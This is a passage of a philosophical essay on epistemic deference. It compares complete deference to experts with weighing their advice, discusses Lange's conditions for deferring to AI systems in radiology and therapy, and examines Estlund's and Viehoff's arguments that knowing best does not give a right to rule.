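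Complete deference also protects people from their own biases. Lackey grants that someone who is bad at recognizing sexism would do better to accept a perceptive colleague's judgment than to check it against his own impressions, since his bias would affect the checking too.

Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, points out that the collector can also form no belief about a painting. If he did that whenever he and the valuer disagreed, he would avoid 6 false beliefs but miss 36 true ones. This is worthwhile only if he minds a false belief more than six times as much as he values a true one. Zagzebski replies that the valuer can suspend judgement too, and that the collector should do so when the valuer does. She admits that someone who hates error enough might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

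A collector who defers completely discards some information about how sure to be. When he and the valuer agree, she is right about 54 paintings out of 58, which is 93%. When they disagree, she is right 86% of the time. If he ignored his own opinion, he would be 90% confident in both cases, which is slightly too low in the first and slightly too high in the second. He would still pick the right answer as often as anyone could, but the difference in confidence might matter if he were deciding whether to pay for a second valuation.

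This depends on the non-expert's errors being independent of the expert's, as they might be if he sometimes noticed things she missed. If he had only part of her evidence, and she had already used all of it perfectly, his disagreement would be no evidence that she was wrong. The case for deferring completely therefore depends largely on whether the expert has already taken into account everything the non-expert knows.

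### Lackey's objections

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers whose word is evidence to weigh. She denies that the track-record argument supports anything stronger. The collector could still count his own opinion but give the valuer's so much weight that he always reached her answer. He would be right about 90 paintings, just as he would if he discarded his own reasons. This objection succeeds, because the argument shows that he should end up with her answer but not what he should do with his own reasons in getting there.

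Lackey also thinks other rules would beat complete deference. The collector might follow the valuer except when he is certain that she is wrong. Suppose he feels certain about 7 of the 42 paintings they disagree on. If he is right about 5 of them, the exception raises his score from 90 to 93. But if his certainty is unrelated to whether he is right, he will be right about only 1 of the 7, and his score will fall to 85. The exception helps only if he is right more than half the times he uses it, although he is right in just one disagreement in seven overall. Grundmann cites research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggesting that incompetent people tend not to notice their incompetence. Lackey also suggests making an exception when one *knows* the expert is wrong. Following that rule could never do any harm, but a collector who merely feels certain will think he is following it.

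Her other objections concern what happens to people who defer completely. Members of a white supremacist group or a cult may sincerely judge that the group's teachings will survive their reflection better than anything they could work out alone. They are probably right, because they reflect using beliefs the group gave them. They then meet Zagzebski's second condition, so on her account it is rational for them to believe what the group teaches. Members meet this condition more easily when the group is more isolated.

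People who defer completely also can't easily reject an absurd claim. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills more than his judgement that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey objects that comparing what the doctor says with what one already believes looks very much like weighing evidence, and that someone who goes on trusting the authority is then rational to believe whatever he says. In Lackey's example, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has plenty of evidence against this, but the pastor's word is supposed to replace it. Lackey wonders how the claim could even strike the churchgoer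 as absurd once her other evidence no longer counts.

Two authorities may contradict each other. If each one's word replaces all the listener's other reasons, he has no reasons left for choosing between them.

Finally, Lackey considers someone who loses faith in the authority he has deferred to for years. Because he had no need to look for evidence, listen to the other side or think the question through, he now has very little basis for forming his own view.

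### Grundmann's replies

Grundmann defends complete deference by restricting what it covers. He starts with a pupil, Sara, who learns that according to Einstein two events can be neither simultaneous nor not simultaneous. This contradicts all her experience. But Einstein had the same everyday experience of clocks and thunderstorms, and he was far better at working out what it implied. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly less convinced than he was. Since he probably responded correctly to all the evidence, including hers, any movement away from his view is probably a mistake.

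This argument does not rest on anyone's track record, so it avoids Lackey's point that one could keep one's own reasons and always let the expert's judgement outweigh them. It applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacked, that he relied on reasons from outside physics, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. A patient often does have reason to think he has evidence his surgeon lacks. If he has had a pain in his back since the scan and hasn't mentioned it, the surgeon has not taken it into account. Her judgement does not replace that evidence, so it is sensible for him to tell her about the pain.

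Grundmann limits the reasons an expert's word replaces to those that belong to her field, and he defines a field by its methods. An astronomer is much better than other people at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it has appeared in the sky. For the same reason, a doctor with a brain scan has no authority to tell a patient that he isn't in pain.

Given this limit, Grundmann rejects Zagzebski's answer about the pills. If the doctor's word has made the patient's own medical opinions unusable, the patient can't use them to dismiss the doctor. Similarly, however many times Fred looks at the widgets, their looking red never counts against what his colleague told him about the light. He would need a different kind of information, such as that his colleague was lying.

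The patient usually has other kinds of information too. He has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, so this doctor must disagree with nearly every other doctor. Non-experts can also use logic. If five friends share a restaurant bill of 242 euros and one of them works out that each owes 450, the others can see that he is wrong without redoing his sum, because a share can't be larger than the whole. Knowledge from another field can help as well. If a weather forecaster predicts a shower of potatoes, a non-expert can object that potatoes grow underground, so the wind is unlikely to pick them up. A non-expert can also reject an expert's claim that there are no experts, since believing her would remove the reason to believe her. By Grundmann's count, these resources deal with six of his eight examples of outrageous claims.

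Grundmann accepts the consequences of the other two cases. If the patient's community had no news of medicine elsewhere, the patient would have no grounds for thinking his doctor eccentric, and it would be rational for him to believe that he should take the pills. The churchgoer, in an equally isolated community, should believe her pastor. Grundmann adds that a patient might reasonably want a second opinion before acting on such advice, but he thinks this applies to any high-stakes treatment.

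He probably concedes too much about the pills. Four thousand an hour is more than one a second, day and night, so the patient could work out without any outside information that he would never be able to sleep. The concession would matter more if the doctor prescribed forty pills a day. A patient with no other source of medical knowledge couldn't rule that out, but then it no longer seems absurd for him to believe the doctor. Much of the original example's force comes from facts unrelated to medicine. The pastor is a harder case because his claim is false but has no comparable flaw.

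The last step is to deny that sounding absurd is any evidence against a claim. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers to let her switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but about 85% of people don't switch, because they think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. Similarly, if 12 metres were added to a rope that fits tightly round the equator, it would hang about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess that it would barely rise.

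Grundmann thinks a feeling of absurdity may be a good guide in ordinary life but is biased against experts, who are more likely than other people to say things that clash with what everybody believes. Lackey asks how a claim can strike people as absurd when their evidence no longer counts. It can because they still have that evidence, just as the widgets still look red to Fred.

### The objections that survive

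The objection from absurd claims is now weak, because complete deference lets people reject most of the claims they should reject and requires them to accept some they would be foolish to dismiss.

But one of Grundmann's own examples causes trouble for his view. He says, correctly, that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, did the same calculation independently and all got the same answer, they would outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, six people as good as the collector would be enough if they all agreed. They could not outweigh the expert together if each person's opinion had no weight. So the collector's opinion must have some weight even when he is alone, though not enough to change his answer. Complete deference is therefore right about which answer he should accept, but it goes too far in giving his opinion no weight.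 The exception is a case like Sara's, in which the expert has already used everything the non-expert has.

The objection about cults still stands too, since Grundmann accepts the case of the isolated pastor and says only that rational beliefs are sometimes false. Lackey's alternative may not do better, because someone who grew up in a closed community and carefully weighed all her evidence would be weighing what its leaders had chosen to tell her. The two views differ if she finds a book that argues against the pastor. On Lackey's view she can weigh its arguments straight away, while on Grundmann's she can't use her own assessment of them but can use the fact that other people who seem to know about morals disagree with the pastor.

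That reply works only when most experts are on one side. If two surgeons of equal standing disagree about a patient's operation, he has no majority to follow, and complete deference rules out using his own medical opinions. Zagzebski concedes that when authorities compete, it is important to distinguish degrees of authority, but a patient who ranks his surgeons is already weighing evidence about them.

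A related difficulty is that expertise in a field doesn't give someone authority on every question in it. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), which assumes that authorities give preemptive reasons, a person's authority on a question depends on whether her belief about it is well founded. A surgeon with an excellent record may have formed a hasty view of one scan. Her patient would have to look into that before deferring, which is hard to reconcile with simply taking her word. Grundmann admits that when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak or second-hand, her judgement only partly replaces a layperson's reasons. He thinks the evidence is stronger in most real cases, but a patient who knows only that his surgeon works at a respectable hospital may wonder whether his is one of them.

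Lackey's worry about people whose authority fails them is the hardest to answer, because those people never collected evidence of their own. Grundmann does allow a layperson to accept what the expert says and then practise reasoning about the question privately, without relying on the results, until he regularly reaches the expert's answers by himself. He could then use his own reasoning if the expert failed him. But this practice takes time, and most people defer to experts because they have none to spare. A man who has trusted one surgeon for ten years and then learns that she invented her results can do little except find another surgeon.

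## The case for weighing expert advice

A patient who defers completely to a good surgeon will usually end up with the right answer, but he gives his own opinion no weight even when it deserves a little. On the total evidence view, he should treat her word as strong evidence and add it to everything else he knows. He will usually still agree with her, so the view makes more difference to what experts must explain and to the few cases where a non-expert should go against their advice.

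### The expert as adviser

Lackey calls her version of the view the expert-as-advisor model, and she illustrates it with a trial in which each side calls its own expert. The jurors hear both experts and consider what they say along with the rest of the evidence. Nobody tells the jurors that an expert's word must replace their own reasons. If it had to, there would be little point in having a jury.

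An adviser should give her reasons and respond to people's worries, because she isn't asking them simply to take her word. Lackey still requires an expert to be reliable, but thinks other qualities matter too. If a hospital's ethics consultant is nearly always right but makes families feel bullied, the families may stop listening and end up with fewer true beliefs.

In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist called Matilda orders scans for her patient Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. A very competent colleague, Nancy, reviews the results on Matilda's day off. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy tells Matilda that he has pancreatic cancer, but doesn't have time to explain why she thinks so. Matilda then tells Derek the diagnosis. It is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may well know it. But Lackey thinks she shouldn't have flatly asserted it, because an expert speaking in her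 own field must be able to answer questions and challenges, and Matilda can't. If an expert's authority were all that mattered, Matilda could acceptably answer Derek's questions with "Because I said so."

Defenders of complete deference can accept most of this. The diagnosis is as reliable as Nancy's reading of the scans, whichever doctor passes it on. Derek's problem is that he can't find out what Nancy took into account. If he asks whether the scan might show scarring from an old inflammation of the pancreas, Matilda can't tell him whether Nancy ruled that out or even knew about the inflammation. On Grundmann's view, Derek should set his own evidence aside only if he has no reason to think the expert lacked it, so he needs an answer on that view too. The case therefore supports the claim that experts must be able to answer questions more strongly than the claim that patients should weigh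 expert advice.

Lackey considers an objection based on Hardwig's work. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may know nothing about the subject, and so have nothing to weigh her word against. Lackey replies that the non-expert can still have plenty of evidence about how reliable the scientist is. If she knows far more than he does, her word will nearly always settle the matter. Lackey compares experts to personal trainers, who sometimes almost do the exercises for their clients and at other times sit back and watch. This answers the objection, but it also means a complete beginner will believe the same things whether he weighs the expert's word or defers to it completely.

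Lackey also thinks her model helps people when experts disagree, because someone who can't tell which of two experts is right can still tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better. That is a good way to choose someone to think a problem through with, but a much worse way to find out which of two surgeons is right about an operation, since an incompetent surgeon may also listen very well.

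### Experts who help people understand

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) argues that experts can give people understanding as well as true beliefs. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together, which usually includes seeing how strongly each reason counts for or against a claim. He describes a kind of authority modelled on Socrates, who may not know the answer but can introduce people to new reasons and help them rearrange the ones they already have.

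Suppose a pupil thinks that heavy things fall faster than light ones because he has seen a stone reach the ground before a feather. His teacher could tell him that without air they would fall at the same rate. If he deferred to her completely, he would believe her and stop relying on what he saw. But then he might never learn that his observation was good and that air resistance explains it. Jäger says that teachers generally want their pupils to see where they were right, as well as where they went wrong and why.

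If a non-expert's own reasoning only makes his answers worse, as the track-record argument implies, then an expert who encourages him to reason harms him. Lackey finds this odd, because it would make a good explainer a worse expert. But a pupil can work through his teacher's reasons and, if they don't convince him, still give her answer in the exam.

The best source of true answers may be a poor teacher. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Croce bases his account of authority on the abilities that each kind of authority needs. As Jäger describes it, researchers need qualities like thoroughness and creativity, while people who help novices need generosity and a sense of what the novice is missing. A patient might sensibly accept a brilliant surgeon's diagnosis and then ask his family doctor to explain it. Jäger's argument gives the patient a good reason to keep thinking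 about his own evidence, but it doesn't show that this evidence should change his mind about the diagnosis.

### Reasons the expert has already counted

Suppose a non-expert has no opinion on a yes-or-no question, and an expert who is right 90% of the time answers yes. The non-expert should now think the odds are nine to one in favour of yes. Then he remembers evidence that would be three times as likely if the answer were no. If this evidence is independent of whatever the expert relied on, he should divide nine by three, which lowers the odds to three to one and his confidence in her answer from 90% to 75%. To change his mind, he would need evidence more than nine times as likely if the answer were no.

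If a non-expert weighs his own reason alongside the expert's advice, and the expert has already taken that reason into account, he counts it twice. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann say that experts typically have already considered the non-expert's reason, and have evaluated it better than he could.

Jäger doubts that people can generally assume this. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, whose flying instructor once asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, Bocheński decided to fly at 9,500 feet over one pair of points. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, said "Nonsense!" and told him to fly at 5,500 feet over a different pair. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor got into his plane and took off without answering. Bocheński eventually did as he was told.

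Grundmann describes a similar case in which a student on an introductory logic course is sure that an argument is invalid. His instructor tells him it is valid but is too rushed to explain. The student should believe her, because the whole argument is in front of them both and she has almost certainly seen whatever he has seen. Bocheński had more reason to doubt his instructor, who may never have looked at his calculations. He was right to ask why, but he was probably still right to follow someone who knew the route so well.

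Jäger also questions whether double counting is a problem at all. When a person learns that an expert's belief rests partly on a reason the person already had, that is new information, and Jäger sees no obstacle to adding it to the original reason. But new information doesn't always justify more confidence. Suppose a car owner hears a grinding noise. A mechanic listens to it, weighs it correctly with everything else she has found, and says there is an 80% chance that a bearing is failing. The owner should also think the chance is 80%, and shouldn't raise that figure because of the noise.

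But if the mechanic says only "It's the bearing," she might be 60% sure or 99% sure. A loud grinding noise suggests she is nearer 99%, so the owner's evidence can still affect how confident he should be, even though she has already taken it into account. It would be simpler, though, to ask her how sure she is.

### When overriding pays

Suppose a farmer wants to know each day whether it will rain on his hayfield tomorrow, so that he can decide whether to cut the hay. A forecaster is right 90% of the time. But on 5% of days the wind blows off a lake near his farm, and then she is right only 30% of the time, because her instruments are on the other side of a hill. The farmer can tell when the wind is coming off the lake. Suppose also that wasting a dry day costs him as much as getting his hay wet. Over 1,000 days, his decisions would turn out like this:

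| | Number of days | Right if he follows the forecast | Right if he does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind off the lake | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Other days | 950 | 885 | 65 |

If he always follows the forecast, he will be right on 900 days. If he overrides it only when the wind is off the lake, he will be right on 920, or 92%. But suppose he also starts to override it when his knee aches, which happens on 50 of the other days and has nothing to do with the weather. The forecaster is right on about 47 of those days, so his total drops to about 877, or 87.7%, which is worse than if he had never overridden her. About 23 of these knee-based overrides would be enough to cancel out what he gained from knowing about the lake.

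On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding an expert helps only in cases where she is right less than half the time. If the forecaster were right on 60% of the days when the wind was off the lake, less often than usual, the farmer should trust her less on those days but still follow her advice.

The rule changes if one mistake costs more than the other. If wet hay costs the farmer nine times as much as a wasted day, he should leave the hay standing whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose the forecaster says it will be dry and the farmer thinks there is an 85% chance that she is right. He should believe her, but he still shouldn't cut, because that leaves a 15% chance of rain.

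When there are more than two possible answers, a non-expert who knows that the expert is probably wrong also needs to know which other answer is better. If a doctor choosing between five diagnoses is right 30% of the time, a patient who rejects her diagnosis and picks one of the other four at random will be right only 17.5% of the time.

The example favors the farmer by assuming he knows how badly the forecaster does when the wind is off the lake. If he consults her on 100 days each summer, only about five will have that wind, so he would need years of careful records to find out. People also tend to overrate their own reasons, and he may remember the day his knee was right better than the days it was wrong. If he does have good evidence about the lake, he should tell the forecaster, and once she allows for it, he will have no reason left to override her.

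### Lange's rule for AI systems

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the total evidence view to AI systems that are more reliable than the people using them. He thinks complete deference is even riskier with these systems than with human experts. People who know that a system has an excellent record may assume that its output already accounts for their own reasons when it doesn't. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis may be unable to say why she believes it. Lange adds that human experts sometimes show that they may be wrong by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and that AI systems offer no such clues. His point about clues is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which can easily contradict itself.

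According to Lange, people should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

1. The question falls outside the field in which tests have shown the system to be reliable.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
4. The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

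Otherwise, they should defer.

Suppose a radiologist uses a program that detects lung disease on chest X-rays more reliably than she does. She should hesitate to accept its answer if the patient is a child and the program's makers tested it only on adults, or if it has repeatedly mistaken ribs for tumours. She should also hesitate if an equally good program disagrees, or if she knows that an earlier operation left a metal clip in the patient's chest. In the last case, Lange says, she can either tell the program about the clip and ask again, or weigh that information against the program's answer herself.

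A person can stop deferring to advice without overriding it. When the radiologist learns that nobody has tested the program on children, she has a good reason to examine the X-ray herself or ask a colleague. But the lack of testing doesn't justify reporting the opposite of the program's finding, since the program may still be right about most children.

Lange thinks his rule would help specialists keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for these situations. It would also give people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to keep humans in control of AI systems, since somebody has to notice when a system is outside its field or has missed something. The argument about skills is weaker than the argument about control. If the program is nearly always right and the four situations rarely arise, the radiologist will spend most of her time agreeing with it. She needs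 skill to catch its mistakes, but following the rule may not give her enough practice to maintain that skill.

In 2025, Lange thought that few existing systems would easily meet his standard, though some narrow medical-imaging systems came close. A system needs a record of accuracy in its field, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when it fails, so a more accurate model doesn't automatically deserve more deference. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the stricter position that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding that expertise requires. On that account, though, a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can become an expert. Understanding matters if the radiologist wants someone to teach her, but if the program finds tumours that she misses, she has good reason to believe it whether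 or not it understands anything.

### Chatbots in therapy

Therapy is a harder case because the patient wants more than correct answers. Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues, in *Human-Like Epistemic Trust?*, argue that the idea of trusting someone as a source of knowledge runs into problems when people apply it to chatbots in mental healthcare. Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, accepts this but points out that patients will treat what chatbots tell them as reasons anyway. He thinks patients should give it weight in proportion to how reliable the chatbot has proved, and that the right weight depends on context.

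Lange considers complete deference especially harmful in psychotherapy, which is meant to develop people's self-knowledge, their capacity for critical reflection and their ability to bring different reasons together. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he is angry with his father and simply believes the answer. Even if the answer is correct, he has had no practice in recognizing his own feelings, so he needs the chatbot to act more like a coach.

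Lange leaves open whether people can keep up this kind of measured deference. Users tend to treat chatbots as people after long use, so they may gradually come to almost trust them. If that happens to most patients within a few weeks, telling them to weigh the chatbot's advice carefully will not protect them for long.

### How far this differs from complete deference

In practice, Lange's rule is very close to Grundmann's version of complete deference, because Grundmann's limits on deference cover much the same situations as Lange's four conditions. If none of these situations arises, both philosophers tell the radiologist to accept the program's answer.

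This holds even if she has looked carefully at the same X-ray and still thinks the program is wrong. Lange says she should add the program's answer to her own reasons, not replace them with it. But under his rule, those reasons can't change her conclusion unless the program missed one of them. Lackey would let her keep her own view if she were certain enough. Lange's rule is probably safer for someone much less reliable than the program, since that person will usually be wrong when the two disagree. A radiologist who is nearly as good as the program could reasonably count herself as the comparable expert in Lange's third condition.

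In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, Rico Hauswald criticizes attempts to rescue complete deference by weakening it. He argues that some of these accounts can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an expert. The same objection applies to Lange's rule when the layperson and the expert have exactly the same evidence. But the objection is serious only if laypeople in that position are right fairly often, and there is little reason to expect that they are.

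The two views do differ when two equally reliable programs give opposite answers. On the total evidence view, the radiologist can use her own reading of the X-ray to decide between them, which complete deference rules out.

They also encourage different habits. A radiologist who has stopped forming her own opinions will struggle to notice that the program keeps mistaking ribs for tumours, and she may not think to mention the metal clip. If she intends to weigh the program's answers, she has reason to read each X-ray before looking at them. This takes time, and on most days she will reach the same diagnosis she would have got by copying the program's.

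## Why knowing best may not give a right to decide

A patient could believe everything his surgeon tells him about his aneurysm and still ask why she should decide whether he has the operation. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to politics, where those who claim to know best would rule millions of people who never asked for their help.

### The expert/boss fallacy

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) calls the step from "I know best" to "I may rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". His answer to anyone who takes it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

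He sets out the case for rule by experts, which he calls epistocracy, as three premises:

1. There are true standards for judging political decisions, and they don't depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
2. A relatively small number of people know these standards better than others do.
3. Their superior knowledge justifies their having political authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts the first premise, which some democrats deny. If no political decision were better than any other, people who campaigned for civil rights laws because they thought them just would have been deeply confused. And if democracy mattered only because it gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the result, tossing a coin between the candidates would be just as good and much cheaper. He also accepts the second premise. It doesn't require anyone to be infallible, and people can deserve equal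 respect even though upbringing and education give some of them better judgement than others. So he has to reject the third premise.

In a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund tested the third premise by replacing economists with Catholics as the experts. If whoever knows best may make laws and force other people to obey them, then we could decide whether Catholics have a right to rule just by finding out whether they are correct. If that is the wrong way to decide the matter for Catholics, it is hard to see why it would be the right way for economists.

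In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund says that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" isn't one. He therefore needs a principle that explains why knowing best doesn't make someone boss.

### The acceptability requirement

His principle is that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. "Qualified" is his more neutral word for what other philosophers call reasonable. Many mistaken views count as qualified. Even if the pope really does know God's will, an atheist can reasonably doubt it, so the pope's knowledge doesn't justify forcing Catholic law on him. The views of Nazis and of people who simply want power over others don't qualify. If every actual objection counted, almost no law would be legitimate, since somebody objects to nearly everything.

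Estlund thinks no claim that some adults have better political judgement than others would pass this test. The best candidate is the claim behind John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because education probably does help people judge political questions. But educated people may also differ from everyone else in race, class or religion, and these differences might distort their judgement more than education improves it. Landa and Pevnick (2019) call this the demographic objection. The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the 2006 debate, had controlled for such factors in his research. Estlund replied that a citizen could still reasonably suspect there were others nobody had thought of, though he didn't claim that there were.

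Unequal voting formally and permanently places some people under others, while under majority rule a voter is subject to the majority only on the decisions he loses. Estlund accepts that majorities still rule minorities, and democracy might seem to fail the test as well, because people who lose a vote also have to obey others whose judgement they doubt. But unequal voting adds a further subjection that needs its own justification, and if there isn't one, people should have equal votes.

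### Caplan's and Lippert-Rasmussen's objections

Caplan thinks that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". In *The Circularity of General Acceptability*, published in Cato Unbound, he suspects that Estlund's test is really a popularity contest. If so, Estlund would be trying to prove that democracy is best by assuming that political power needs popular approval.

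Estlund rebuts the charge of circularity in *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). Under his test, an arrangement fails if any reasonable person could object to it, regardless of how many people like it. The test would have favored rule by economists over democracy if every reasonable point of view could have accepted that economists had superior political wisdom.

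Caplan's other challenge is harder to answer. He considers the average American's economic opinions "at least moderately crazy and vicious", and he asks how wrong a majority can be before it is too unreasonable to rule. Estlund said only that he hoped to return to this question, and his book largely leaves open who counts as reasonable. This matters a great deal, because if people who misunderstand foreign trade didn't count, economists might get their extra votes after all.

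In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country in which nearly everyone is a Nazi. The Nazis' objections don't count under Estlund's test, so it doesn't rule out the few decent citizens ruling over the rest. Estlund can accept this, since he never claimed that the test excludes every undemocratic government. But then he and the defenders of epistocracy disagree mainly about whose objections count.

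Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that rule by experts need not mean rule by a tiny elite. Teachers' votes might count for more in a referendum on schools, and judges' votes in one on criminal justice. He thinks nobody can reasonably reject unequal votes on grounds that apply just as well to equal ones. A suspicion that the educated have undiscovered biases is such a ground, because majorities have often turned out to be prejudiced and are just as open to that suspicion.

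Estlund's best reply is probably the one about permanent subjection. People with equal votes don't need to show that their judgement is better than anyone else's, because none of them is asking for a higher rank. The reply works if equality is the right starting point, but a member of a minority who expects the majority to treat him badly might prefer to start by asking which system would make better decisions.

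Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the third premise for a reason of his own, which applies even if everybody agrees who the experts are. The best choice open to an expert may be worse than a mediocre choice open to other people. Suppose a physiotherapist prescribes exercises that would restore 90% of the movement in a man's knee if he did them every day. He resents being told what to do, skips most of them, and recovers only 50%. If he had chosen his own exercises, he would have picked a programme that restores 70% and kept to it. He would get a better result by choosing for himself, even though she knows more about knees. The argument fails if he would have followed her programme just as faithfully, and it gives him no reason to ignore her advice.

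### Advice that nobody has to obey

In Stephen Darwall's best-known example, as McBride presents it in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, a man has good reason to save for his retirement and would do best to simply follow a financial expert's directives. Darwall thinks the expert still has no authority over him. If the man spends the money on a boat, he may be foolish, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone he had a duty to obey.

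Raz's normal justification thesis holds that a person normally has authority over someone who would do better by treating her directives as binding. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall objects that the thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A lazy man might benefit greatly from treating his neighbour as his boss, but that wouldn't give the neighbour authority over him.

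Raz agrees that the financial expert has no practical authority, but denies that his thesis implies otherwise. Once she has told the man which pension fund to choose and he believes her, she no longer knows better than he does which one to pick, so he gains nothing more by treating her advice as an order. Raz also takes her advice to mean only that if the man is going to invest in a pension fund, he should pick this one. McBride notes that she would need to know a very broad range of things to tell him to invest regardless of what else he might want to do with the money.

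Raz's reply works well for a man who needs only information. But suppose the man believes his financial adviser's advice every month but never acts on it, and he would save more if he treated her instructions as orders. He now knows what she knows about the funds, yet he would still benefit from obeying her. Even then, he doesn't seem to owe her obedience, so Darwall's objection still applies to this version of the case.

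Raz adds that expertise matters to practical authority, but only in combination with other things, such as a need for people to coordinate. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, uses a distinction of David Enoch's to explain why the need to coordinate makes a difference. Someone who reminds a friend that it is his grandmother's birthday points out a reason he already had to call her. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives a driver a new reason to stop. Advice is usually like the reminder. But if drivers have no settled side of the road, an official who tells them all to keep left changes what each of them should do, because they need to drive on the same side and now have a way to coordinate.

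Peter concludes that expertise can give someone authority when her directives trigger reasons in this way. She thinks there isn't enough reliable expertise in many political disputes, such as those over abortion and climate change, to give anyone such authority. People can still owe it to one another to follow a procedure they have agreed on, much as two sides in a dispute can accept an arbitrator without knowing who is right.

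She also argues, against Darwall, that people are accountable for their beliefs, and therefore for acting against what they ought to believe. Anyone who knows the facts can criticize a man who ignores good evidence about pensions, but it doesn't follow that the financial expert in particular is entitled to make him sell the boat.

### When finding the expert is as hard as the question

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues against rule by experts without relying on what reasonable people could accept. He grants that expertise can justify authority in principle. People have moral duties, and those who are bad at working out what their duties require should look for ways to do better, such as following the directives of someone more reliable. That person's authority is then justified because it compensates for the followers' poor judgement. But it can't do that if they are just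 as bad at working out whom to obey.

Suppose a man gets 70% of some yes-or-no questions right on his own. He can instead obey one of two advisers, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is never right. Obeying improves his score only if he picks the better adviser more than about 78% of the time, because 90% of 78% is roughly 70%. This fits Viehoff's claim that people usually have to be quite a bit more reliable at recognizing an authority than at judging the matter themselves.

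But suppose the bad adviser is right half the time. The man could choose between the two advisers by tossing a coin and still be right 70% of the time, so he will gain if he is even slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Viehoff's requirement is therefore too strict when following the wrong person does little harm. It is more plausible in politics, where following the wrong person can be disastrous.

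Two features of political authority make the requirement especially hard to meet. Governments decide how to balance competing values, not just how to achieve what people already want, so experts who ruled would have to be experts on moral questions. They would also rule nearly everyone, so most citizens would have to recognize the same experts.

Citizens who disagree deeply about morality will pick different moral experts, because each has to rely on his own considered view of moral questions to check whether someone has a good record on them. By contrast, someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits him, and two people with different views about medicine can both see that one doctor cures more patients than another. Citizens might agree about who is unbiased, but a large country contains many unbiased people, and lack of bias alone doesn't show which of them should rule.

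Viehoff allows that a person can sometimes recognize that someone else is a better moral judge. Suppose a woman often disagrees with a friend when she has to judge quickly, but usually agrees with him after a few days' thought. She then has good evidence that he judges better than she does when there is no time to think. But other citizens will come to agree with different people, so this kind of evidence won't lead them all to accept the same ruler.

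Perhaps people could benefit from obeying experts without knowing that they were experts, as small children do when they obey their parents. If citizens obeyed everybody with a certain title, and its holders happened to be wise, the citizens would do well for a while. But titles bring money and admiration, so unwise people would try to acquire them. Citizens who had never known why the title mattered wouldn't notice that it had stopped being a sign of wisdom. The state can step in when parents raise their children badly, but normally nobody can step in when a whole country is ruled badly.

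Voters can still prefer competent candidates. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that experts should fill offices people already have other reasons to obey. If citizens need an official to coordinate their efforts, they are better off with a reliable one, even if they can't tell that she is reliable. Viehoff thinks this gives some reason to put experts in office, but that it must be weighed against other reasons, including the value of making decisions as equals.

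His argument depends on how much people actually disagree. In a small community that shares a moral outlook, nearly everyone might recognize the same wise elder, and the argument would be much weaker. Estlund's requirement would still apply there, because it also covers reasonable objections that people could make but don't.

### One client and one professional

A patient can choose a good surgeon without agreeing with his neighbours about who the best one is, and he can look at where she trained and whether patients have often sued her. Few people could reasonably deny that she knows more than he does about arteries. So the obstacles that Estlund and Viehoff find in politics mostly disappear when the question is purely medical.

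A surgeon who knows best still needs an answer to "What makes you boss?" Estlund thinks that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not her expertise. Even some defenders of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, agree with him about individual clients. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by Caplan, quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan, who accepts that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone. Brennan wants to keep incompetent people from voting because he thinks citizens have a right not to be ruled incompetently. That reasoning doesn't help the surgeon, because a man who turns down an operation out of ignorance may be making a terrible mistake but isn't ruling anyone else.

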